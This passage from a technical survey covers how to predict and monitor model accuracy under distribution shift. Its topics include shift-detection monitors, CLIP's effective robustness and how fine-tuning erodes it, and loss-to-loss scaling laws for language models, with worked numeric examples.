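Garg and colleagues show that no version of these methods can work for every shift, because label shift and covariate shift can produce exactly the same new inputs with different labels.

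Suppose the flu app relies on fever alone and is right for 90% of users with flu and 70% of those without it. In summer, 10% of users have flu and 36% have a fever. In winter, the developers see that 60% of users have a fever. Flu may have become more common, or fevers of every kind may have become more common while the chance that a feverish user has flu stayed the same.

| | More flu (label shift) | More fevers of every kind (covariate shift) |
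|---|---|---|
| Users with a fever | 60% | 60% |
| Users with flu | 50% | 16% |
| Accuracy of the app | 80% | 54% |

The app receives the same inputs in both winters and gives the same answers with the same confidence. Any other models would also agree equally often in both winters. A method that uses only this information must give the same accuracy estimate for both, so it is wrong by at least 12.8 points in one of them.

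Garg and colleagues proved that perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting. Assumptions about the shift must also determine the probability of each label for each new input. Someone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier for the new setting, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

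Methods differ in what they assume. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, reweight labelled examples from the old data so that their features and the model's predictions are distributed nearly as in the new data, then calculate the weighted accuracy. They assume that some model would do well in both settings. On tabular data, their estimates had 30% to 70% less error than those of earlier methods. But they write that no reweighting method can be expected to work if the old and new settings are incompatible. In the flu example, reweighting by fever would give an estimated accuracy of 54%, which is right in only one of the winters.

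*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that changes in variables a language model cannot detect from the text can compromise its evaluation.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Some operators only need a warning when accuracy has fallen too far. This is difficult because many large shifts do no harm. Suppose a model is right for 98% of patients under 80 and 60% of older ones. If a clinic gets many more 30-year-olds and fewer 50-year-olds, accuracy stays the same even though the data change greatly. If the share of patients over 80 rises from 5% to 15%, accuracy falls from 96.1% to 92.3%.

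*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor based on disagreement between models and proves that, under assumptions about the shift, the monitor detects harmful shifts and rarely raises an alarm for harmless ones. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to TabPFN and TabICL, two foundation models for tables. These models take labelled rows along with new rows and predict the missing labels without further training.

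The CALD monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on some labelled in-distribution rows while changing its answers on a batch of new rows. If the new rows resemble the labelled ones, changing those answers interferes with the labelled rows, and the loss on them stays high. The model can do both more easily when the new rows are different, so the loss is lower. Operators first repeat the procedure on many batches of ordinary data, then set the alarm to go off when the loss is lower than in 95% of those trials.

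Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD and 15 other detectors on 14 datasets, counting a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table gives the share of batches on which CALD correctly raised an alarm for a harmful shift or correctly raised none for a harmless one.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct with TabPFN | Correct with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 100% | 100% |
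| Hospital readmission (diabetes) | +2.3 | 8% | 0% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 2% | 0% |
| Tumour slides | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Forest cover | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

On the income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 other detectors raised an alarm on every batch. CALD had the best overall balance between missed harm and false alarms, though it was almost always wrong on the readmission and bank data. These results may be slightly optimistic because the researchers used known OOD data to choose a training setting for each dataset, although a fixed setting gave similar average results.

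They prove that no monitor that uses only features can avoid this weakness entirely. The loss of accuracy depends on how many new examples fall where the model makes mistakes, such as among the patients over 80, but the monitor also responds to changes elsewhere. Their proof that CALD detects shifts covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten datasets they checked met the proof's condition. The method does not cover concept shift.

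### Language models' confidence on new tasks

People also use language models for prediction tasks where they have no labelled examples, not even from an earlier setting. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is possible to tell in advance how well a model will do on such a task. The 316 tasks, drawn from 31 tables of data, included predicting from a person's survey answers whether they have diabetes.

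Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were somewhat related to actual performance for GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, but not for the smaller ones. The best indicator of performance was how widely a model's predicted probabilities varied between people, since a model that gives everyone nearly the same risk is probably not distinguishing between them. Across the 31 original tasks, this spread had an R² of 0.61 with the AUC of GPT-4o, but only 0.27 with that of Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-4o-mini, the average AUC was 0.72 over all tasks and 0.84 over those with a spread of at least 0.4.

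A model's performance on one survey question was a poor guide to its performance on another from the same survey. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in AUC, and the remaining variation was between tasks within the same dataset. A researcher who validates a model on survey questions with known answers therefore learns little about how it will do on the others.

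On individual cases, more extreme probabilities tended to go with more accurate answers, but this relation was weakest on the tasks where the model made the most errors. The strongest of the four models estimated its own chances of success most accurately, and all four are at least two years old, so current models may do better.

Two studies examined confidence in individual answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method of adjusting confidence. When the test questions were in different languages from those used for calibration, the method reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.14 to 0.08. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared confidence measures that need no labels on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. For short answers, the probability the model assigned to its whole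 answer worked best on average. For long answers, every measure was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

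## CLIP and effective robustness

Most of the lines in the earlier sections describe models trained on a single dataset. Better designs, longer training and more images of the same kind usually moved a model along its line, not above it. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was well above the lines for ImageNet models. Researchers have since disagreed about how to interpret this gap. Their disagreement matters for prediction because a line fitted to older models can't accurately predict the performance of a new model that doesn't lie on it.

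### Measuring the height above a line

Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

where β is the baseline, meaning the OOD accuracy that the line for ordinary models gives at this model's ID accuracy. They fitted the baseline on the logit scale, which turns an accuracy a into ln(a / (1 − a)). It stretches the ends much as the probit scale does, and gives almost equally straight lines.

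Suppose a baseline has a slope of 0.9 and an offset of −0.5. An ID accuracy of 80% has a logit of 1.386, so the line gives 0.9 × 1.386 − 0.5 = 0.748, or an accuracy of 67.9%. If model A has this ID accuracy and gets 72% on the new data, its effective robustness is 4.1 points. The table adds two more invented models.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy from the line | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
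|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 67.9% | 72% | +4.1 |
| B | 88% | 78.5% | 77% | −1.5 |
| C | 60% | 46.6% | 55% | +8.4 |

Model C has the highest effective robustness of the three models but is the worst one to use. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy from applying a method to a model. If a new training method turned model B into model C, effective robustness would rise by 9.9 points, but relative robustness would be −22 points. A useful method needs both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

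### What lifted ImageNet models off the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They fitted the baselines to 78 ordinary models. Another 86 models used methods meant to increase robustness, such as training on adversarial examples, and 30 had trained on much more data than the standard 1.2 million ImageNet images.

Many of the robustness methods worked on artificial changes but gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on corrupted images, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Developers therefore can't assume that making a model resistant to blur and noise will improve its performance on new photographs.

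Adversarial training helped when the test used a model's worst prediction among neighbouring video frames. On one such test, the adversarially trained models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But these models had lost so much ordinary accuracy that relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50s among them.

Only larger and more varied training sets lifted models above the line on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and models trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. A large network trained with JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million images, was 1.1 points above the line, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection was 0.23 points below it. Taori and colleagues trained other models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, which lowered their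 accuracy but left them on the line, so the amount of data alone does not determine effective robustness.

### Classifying images by their captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that the numbers for an image are close to those for its own caption and far from those for the other captions in the batch.

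The trained model can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the model picks the caption closest to the image. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet.

Across seven natural distribution shifts, zero-shot CLIP models cut the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under the shift by up to 75%. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives a baseline for ImageNet-V2, fitted to logit-transformed accuracies with a slope of 0.9225 and an offset of −0.4896. At CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%, the baseline gives 64.2% on ImageNet-V2. CLIP got 70.1%, so its effective robustness is about 6 percentage points.

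Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model not trained on ImageNet cannot exploit patterns found only in ImageNet, though it could still exploit patterns that its web training images share with the test images. When they then trained a new last layer on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under the seven shifts fell slightly. The only significant gain among the shifts was on ImageNet-V2, the closest copy of ImageNet.

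Copies of test images in the training data could also have inflated the scores. Radford and colleagues searched for duplicates of the images in 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. These duplicates rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

CLIP got only 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, less than a linear classifier on raw pixels. A search of its training data found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of generalisation. They wrote that it depends instead on a large enough dataset making all data in-distribution, which they called "a naive assumption".

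### The search for the cause

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions used in training, the captions used for classification, and the loss function.

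To isolate the effect of captions in training, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of the ImageNet training images. They trained models on these images with either the text, as in CLIP, or the usual class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, far below CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

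They also tried the opposite, keeping a set of web images but discarding most of the language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without captions, then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million labels they got by searching the captions for class names. It got 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under the shifts. A CLIP model trained on the same images with all their captions got 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

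The experiments with fractions of a dataset had already ruled out dataset size as the explanation for CLIP's effective robustness. Training on ImageNet images with loss functions similar to CLIP's gave little or no effective robustness. Changing the wording of the captions used for classification sometimes increased effective robustness, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, as in the earlier VGG example.

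Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kinds of images in its training data. Captions help indirectly by letting developers train on varied, unlabelled images. However, the experiments used at most 15 million web images, and outside researchers cannot repeat them on the 400 million used to train the original CLIP because OpenAI has not released those images.

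### A different line for each data source

In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on six public collections of captioned images, taken from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two broader collections of web pages. On ImageNet-V2, models from all six sources followed the same line. On the other shifts, the lines differed, and no source was best throughout. Training on Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, and training on Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

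Models trained on a mixture of two sources had less effective robustness than models trained on the better source alone. When the researchers combined 7.5 million images from the Flickr collection with 7.5 million from LAION, one of the web collections, the resulting models followed a line between those for the two sources. Training on all 30 million images from both sources left the line in almost the same place. Adding data from a source that produces less effective robustness can therefore lower a model's effective robustness, even if the extra data raise its accuracy.

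Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the outputs of a model trained on Flickr and one trained on LAION. The combined model's accuracies lay on the line for models trained on an equal mixture of the two datasets. A developer with a model for each source can therefore estimate the line for a planned mixture without training on it, but still needs labelled images from the new setting.

### When ImageNet is not the training distribution

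ImageNet accuracy is ID accuracy for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP. Comparing the two on ImageNet can therefore be misleading.

Suppose one app learned to name dishes from photos on restaurant websites, and another learned from photos on social media. Both correctly name 80% of the dishes in photos from home kitchens.

| Test pictures | Restaurant app | Social media app |
|---|---|---|
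| Restaurant websites | 95% | 88% |
| Social media | 82% | 92% |
| Home kitchens | 80% | 80% |

With restaurant photographs as the reference, the restaurant app loses 15 points in home kitchens and the social media app loses only 8. With social media pictures as the reference, the restaurant app looks more robust, losing 2 points while the social media app loses 12. Each app looks more robust when the reference is unfamiliar to it, because it starts from a lower score.

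*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found this reversal in real models. CLIP models trained on Flickr images mostly had higher effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 than models trained on ImageNet when the reference was ImageNet, but mostly lower when the reference was held-out Flickr images.

They proposed using both references in one baseline:

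logit of OOD accuracy = w₁ × logit of accuracy on set 1 + w₂ × logit of accuracy on set 2 + offset

This baseline is a plane instead of a line. The next table compares the two baselines for 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or mixtures of them. The error is the models' average distance from each baseline, in percentage points.

| New data | R², ImageNet only | R², both references | Error, ImageNet only | Error, both references |
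|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

When Shi and colleagues used both references, the average effective robustness of models trained only on LAION fell from 6.0 points to zero, and that of the Flickr models fell from 2.6 to 0.8. They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than ordinary classifiers once the comparison accounts for the training data.

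CLIP still recognises more sketches than a ResNet with the same ImageNet accuracy. Using LAION accuracy as a second reference explains this advantage, because LAION contains many drawings and accuracy on its images therefore partly measures how well a model handles them. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) notes that no model was significantly more robust than the others once Flickr images served as a second reference. The paper uses only ImageNet as its reference for this reason, since most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than fine-tuned or ordinary ones by that measure.

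The plane also worked fairly well for models not used to fit it. For published CLIP models trained on LAION, the average error was 2.6 points, compared with 22.6 for the line based on ImageNet alone. On ImageNet-R, the error was still 7.5 points. The method requires a labelled test set from each model's training distribution, so outsiders cannot use it for a model whose developer keeps the training data private.

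### Training CLIP without drawings

If CLIP does well on drawings because it trained on drawings, it should do worse without them. An earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in that reduced dataset, or about 11 million, were renditions such as drawings and paintings. A model could still learn what drawings look like from these images without seeing near-copies of the test images.

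They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the unlabelled images. They set the thresholds strictly enough that about 98% of the images chosen for each group should belong there. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and tested them on benchmarks cleaned in the same way.

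| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing renditions from the training data more than halved accuracy on renditions but did not lower accuracy on natural images. The loss was proportionally about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so collecting more photographs is unlikely to make up for the missing renditions. Adding photographs did help a little, by reducing the number of renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

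The model trained only on natural images kept its effective robustness on other natural images, including ObjectNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore explained much of CLIP's robustness to drawings, but not its robustness to new photographs. Many web photographs show objects from odd angles, so they might help with ObjectNet in the same way that web drawings help with sketches. The experiment did not test this because it removed images by style, not viewpoint.

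For a model trained on a large part of the web, "in-distribution" is therefore a matter of degree. The same test set can measure generalisation for one model and recall of styles seen in training for another. Sketches, for example, were a new kind of image for a ResNet trained on ImageNet and for a CLIP model trained only on photographs, but not for the original CLIP.

### Losing robustness through fine-tuning

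Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model to improve its accuracy on their own task. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In pretrained models, it rose to a peak and then declined. The peak was higher for larger models and for those pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. By the end of fine-tuning, effective robustness had vanished on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

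The models' accuracy on OOD images kept rising, but no longer by more than their ID accuracy predicted, and their effective robustness declined.

At the peak, the pretrained models also got different images right than ordinary models did. Every ordinary model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, but the best pretrained model got about a tenth of these right. This fits Mania and Sra's explanation that models lie on a line because the stronger ones get nearly everything right that the weaker ones do, so a model that breaks this pattern need not stay on the line.

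Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning by also training on some of the pretraining data. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 this way kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet instead of falling to 39%, but its effective robustness was no higher. None of their other remedies worked either.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, had more success by averaging weights. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, the new model has the weights

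θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

with α between 0 and 1. They recommend α = 0.5 when developers know nothing about the new setting. The table gives their results for the largest CLIP model. The effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 comes from applying the baseline of Andreassen and colleagues to these accuracies.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (points) | Average over five shifts |
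|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 5.8 | 73.4% |
| New last layer trained on ImageNet | 85.2% | 75.8% | 0.3 | 72.6% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | −0.1 | 68.6% |
| Average of first and third, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 1.8 | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning the whole network put CLIP back on the ordinary line for ImageNet-V2. Averaging restored about a third of the lost effective robustness there and gave the highest accuracy in every other column. Outside the ImageNet tests, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging raised performance by 3.5 points on the satellite images and 6.2 on the wildlife photographs, while ID performance fell by at most 0.3 points on any of the datasets.

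Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works even though averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a network no better than chance. The fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. When only the last layer is fine-tuned, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. The zero-shot model tends to be more confident on the shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the averaged output tends to follow the model that handles the image better. Wortsman and colleagues could not fully explain why averaging works when the whole network is fine-tuned. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to language models, averaging the weights of early and late checkpoints to keep both the varied answers of the early ones and the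 accuracy of the late ones.

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much robustness a model loses during fine-tuning. In another case of underspecification, Wortsman and colleagues compared two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under the shifts differed by as much as 8 points.

Pretraining on more data can also leave a model less robust after fine-tuning. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned CLIP models on small datasets. The models pretrained on the largest collections, such as the two billion images of LAION-2B, lost the most robustness and ended up less robust than those pretrained on smaller collections. The models pretrained with ordinary class labels did not show this loss.

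The best method of fine-tuning also varies. In the table above, training only the last layer preserved more accuracy under shift than training the whole network. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite order on a different set of image styles, where full fine-tuning had the highest OOD score of seven methods (73%) and training only the last layer had the lowest (61%).

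### Predicting the line for a new pretrained model

Each training dataset has its own line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, such as sketches or hospital images. A developer therefore can't predict a new pretrained model's accuracy on shifted data from its ImageNet accuracy alone. The line for ImageNet-trained models may give a prediction that is far too low, and the line for another web-trained model may give one that is too high or too low. The right line is unknown until someone tests the new model, or several others trained on similar data, on the shifted data.

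Crabbé and colleagues found a possible way to spot non-robust models without labels. In many robust CLIP models, a few of the numbers that represent an image are far larger than the rest. They measured this by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and much higher when some are extreme. None of the non-robust models had such outliers. But some fine-tuned models kept part of their robustness after losing the outliers, so a model without them isn't necessarily fragile. The presence of outliers also doesn't show how accurate a model is.

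Recent tests of vision-language models suggest that accuracy on standard images is still an unreliable guide to accuracy on degraded ones. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested five models on questions about medical images. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points when the images were degraded, falling to about 31%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 50.0% to about 44%, and the medical model MedGemma lost only 3.1 points. These results show that a ranking on clean images can reverse, although five models are too few to fit a baseline and stronger models have since replaced both general-purpose ones.

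In these models, robustness to one change is also a poor guide to robustness to another. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), a version of CLIP designed to be robust did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool a classifier. In the same tests, SigLIP 2, a later CLIP-type model, was the most robust at marking out objects in altered images. Yet *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that SigLIP-family models could score a caption with a wrong attribute, such as a changed colour, above a correct human description. Their strong zero-shot accuracy on standard benchmarks did not reveal this weakness.

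## Language models: predicting loss on one text from loss on another

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss on a text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, one given 10% has a loss of 2.30, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.61, so a lower loss is better. Loss on real text never reaches zero, because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty how "My favourite colour is" continues.

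Measuring loss on plain text requires no labels, since the text contains the right answers. A law firm that can see a model's probabilities could measure the model's loss on its own contracts without labeling them.

### The shifted power law

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a rule that gives a model's loss on one kind of text from its loss on another. They trained 88 models on each of six text collections, 528 in all, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Some of the collections contained almost no computer code, and one contained nothing else. They found that the losses follow a shifted power law:

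L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

- L₀ is the model's loss on text from its training source.
- L₁ is the same model's loss on the new text.
- E₀ is the lowest loss on the training source that any amount of training and any model size could reach.
- E₁ is the loss on the new text that this ideal model of the training source would have.
- K and κ are constants that come from fitting the curve to many models.

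Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimate E₀ and E₁ from a scaling law, which describes how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

loss = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D increase, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E. If we subtract E₀ and E₁ from the two losses and plot the results on logarithmic axes, the shifted power law becomes a straight line with slope κ, much like Basquin's line for metal.

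Suppose developers have trained several models on web pages and found that E₀ = 2.0, E₁ = 2.4, K = 1.2 and κ = 0.8 for legal contracts. A model with a loss of 2.5 on web pages should then have a loss of 1.2 × 0.5^0.8 + 2.4 = 3.09 on contracts.

| Loss on web pages | Predicted loss on contracts |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.60 |
| 2.5 | 3.09 |
| 2.0 (the limit) | 2.40 |

The first reduction of 0.5 in the loss on web pages lowers the loss on contracts by 0.51, and the next reduction of 0.5 lowers it by 0.69. Returns increase like this whenever κ is below 1, as it typically was for the multiple-choice tests. Returns diminish when κ is above 1, as it was when models trained on text with little or no code had to predict code.

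No model trained on these web pages can reach a loss below 2.4 on contracts, but a model trained on contracts might. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found such gaps even between collections that seem similar, so more training on other text can't fully replace training on the target text.

The curves extrapolated well to six models of 3.3 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much computation to train as the largest models in the fit. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that further extrapolation will fail mainly because E₀ and E₁ are hard to estimate. As a model improves, its predicted loss approaches E₁, so an error in E₁ has a growing effect on the prediction.

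They also used the law to compare models trained on different data. They predicted how a large model trained on a new collection would do on multiple-choice questions, using eight small models trained on that collection, along with a large model and a few small ones trained on educational web pages. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true loss. HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, ARC-Easy has school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions.

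| Test | From the old model's training loss | From the old model's loss on the same test | From computation alone | Assuming the same loss as the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and maths | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

Predictions from training loss were good on three of the four tests, but only slightly better than extrapolating from the amount of computation. Predictions from test loss were much less reliable, because they combine the noise of two test measurements.

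### Training data shift the curve

A forecaster also needs to know whether a curve fitted to some models will hold for others. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They changed one aspect of training at a time, retrained the models from scratch, and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve. They also used published models where they could not afford to train their own.

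They compared three main training collections: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages) and a version of The Pile (a mixture of many sources) without copyrighted material. The architectures were Llama and GPT, which are transformers, and Mamba, which processes text very differently. They also varied the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the model's size, the context length (how much text the model can process at once), and optimiser settings such as the learning rate and weight decay.

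Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so loss per token is hard to compare. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore converted loss to bits per byte of text. They measured the area between the original curve and each new one over a range of 2 bits per byte.

| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
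| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

Changing the training data moved the curve about ten times as far as changing anything else. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted it slightly. The next table shows the effect in six models of about 420 million parameters, each after about 8 billion tokens of training. The first loss is averaged over five text collections, and the second is averaged over the right answers to five question sets.

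| Training data | Architecture | Loss on text | Loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu did about as well on ordinary text as those trained on C4, but much better on the questions. About three-quarters of that advantage came from MMLU. The C4 models did slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. CLIP's robustness similarly depended on the kinds of images in its training data.

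The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had only 59 to 420 million parameters. The published models had up to 20 billion, but some had too few checkpoints to fit a curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but their experiments can't establish this for today's commercial models.

The power law also fitted imperfectly at high loss, mostly for models early in training. Finished models are past that stage, but the early checkpoints influenced the fitted constants. A few published models lay noticeably off the expected curves, possibly because they used the same weights to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. Less conventional training methods may also shift the curve; Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite one that gradually adds layers during training.

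### From loss to accuracy

Most users care whether an answer is right, not how much probability the model gave it, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee more right answers. In one experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, followed the power law closely as it fell, but the model's accuracy never rose above chance.

The loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, while accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question with four options where the right one has a probability of 0.4. If the other three share the remaining 0.6 equally, the model answers correctly. If one of them gets nearly all of it, the model answers wrongly,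 but the loss is the same.

A model's loss on the right answer to a question can improve even as the model switches to a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer has 0.05. After more training, these rise to 0.20 and 0.30. The loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model now picks the wrong answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks with five families of models. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. When they instead divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of all the options, the share fell to about 40%. It fell further when they scored each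 answer as right or wrong.

Averaging over many questions may not solve the problem, because the effects of shifting probability between wrong options need not cancel out. Whether such a shift changes the score depends on how close each wrong option's probability was to the right one's. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

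Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a power law fitted the average error on seven fairly easy tests quite well but was systematically wrong for some individual tests. One reason is that a power law has no upper limit, while a weak model's error levels off at the rate for random guessing. They also found that models trained on different data had roughly the same error rate when their loss on a test's correct answers was the same. A developer who knows this loss can therefore roughly estimate accuracy without knowing the training data, but measuring the loss requires the test's answers.

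### After pretraining

Developers give commercial models further training, called post-training, to follow instructions, reason through problems or do particular jobs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested no models fine-tuned for the target task, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied ordinary pretraining.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) pretrained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Before fine-tuning, loss on programming languages from another collection was nearly a linear function of loss on ordinary held-out text. After they fine-tuned the models on Python code, pretraining loss no longer reliably predicted the new loss. The models were small, and fine-tuning on code is only one kind of post-training, but the result is a reason not to apply a pretraining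 curve to a model that has been through post-training.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that the effect of post-training on benchmark scores depends on the task. Models without post-training scored close to the best post-trained models with similar pretraining compute on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below them on difficult maths and instruction following.

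### A few factors behind many scores

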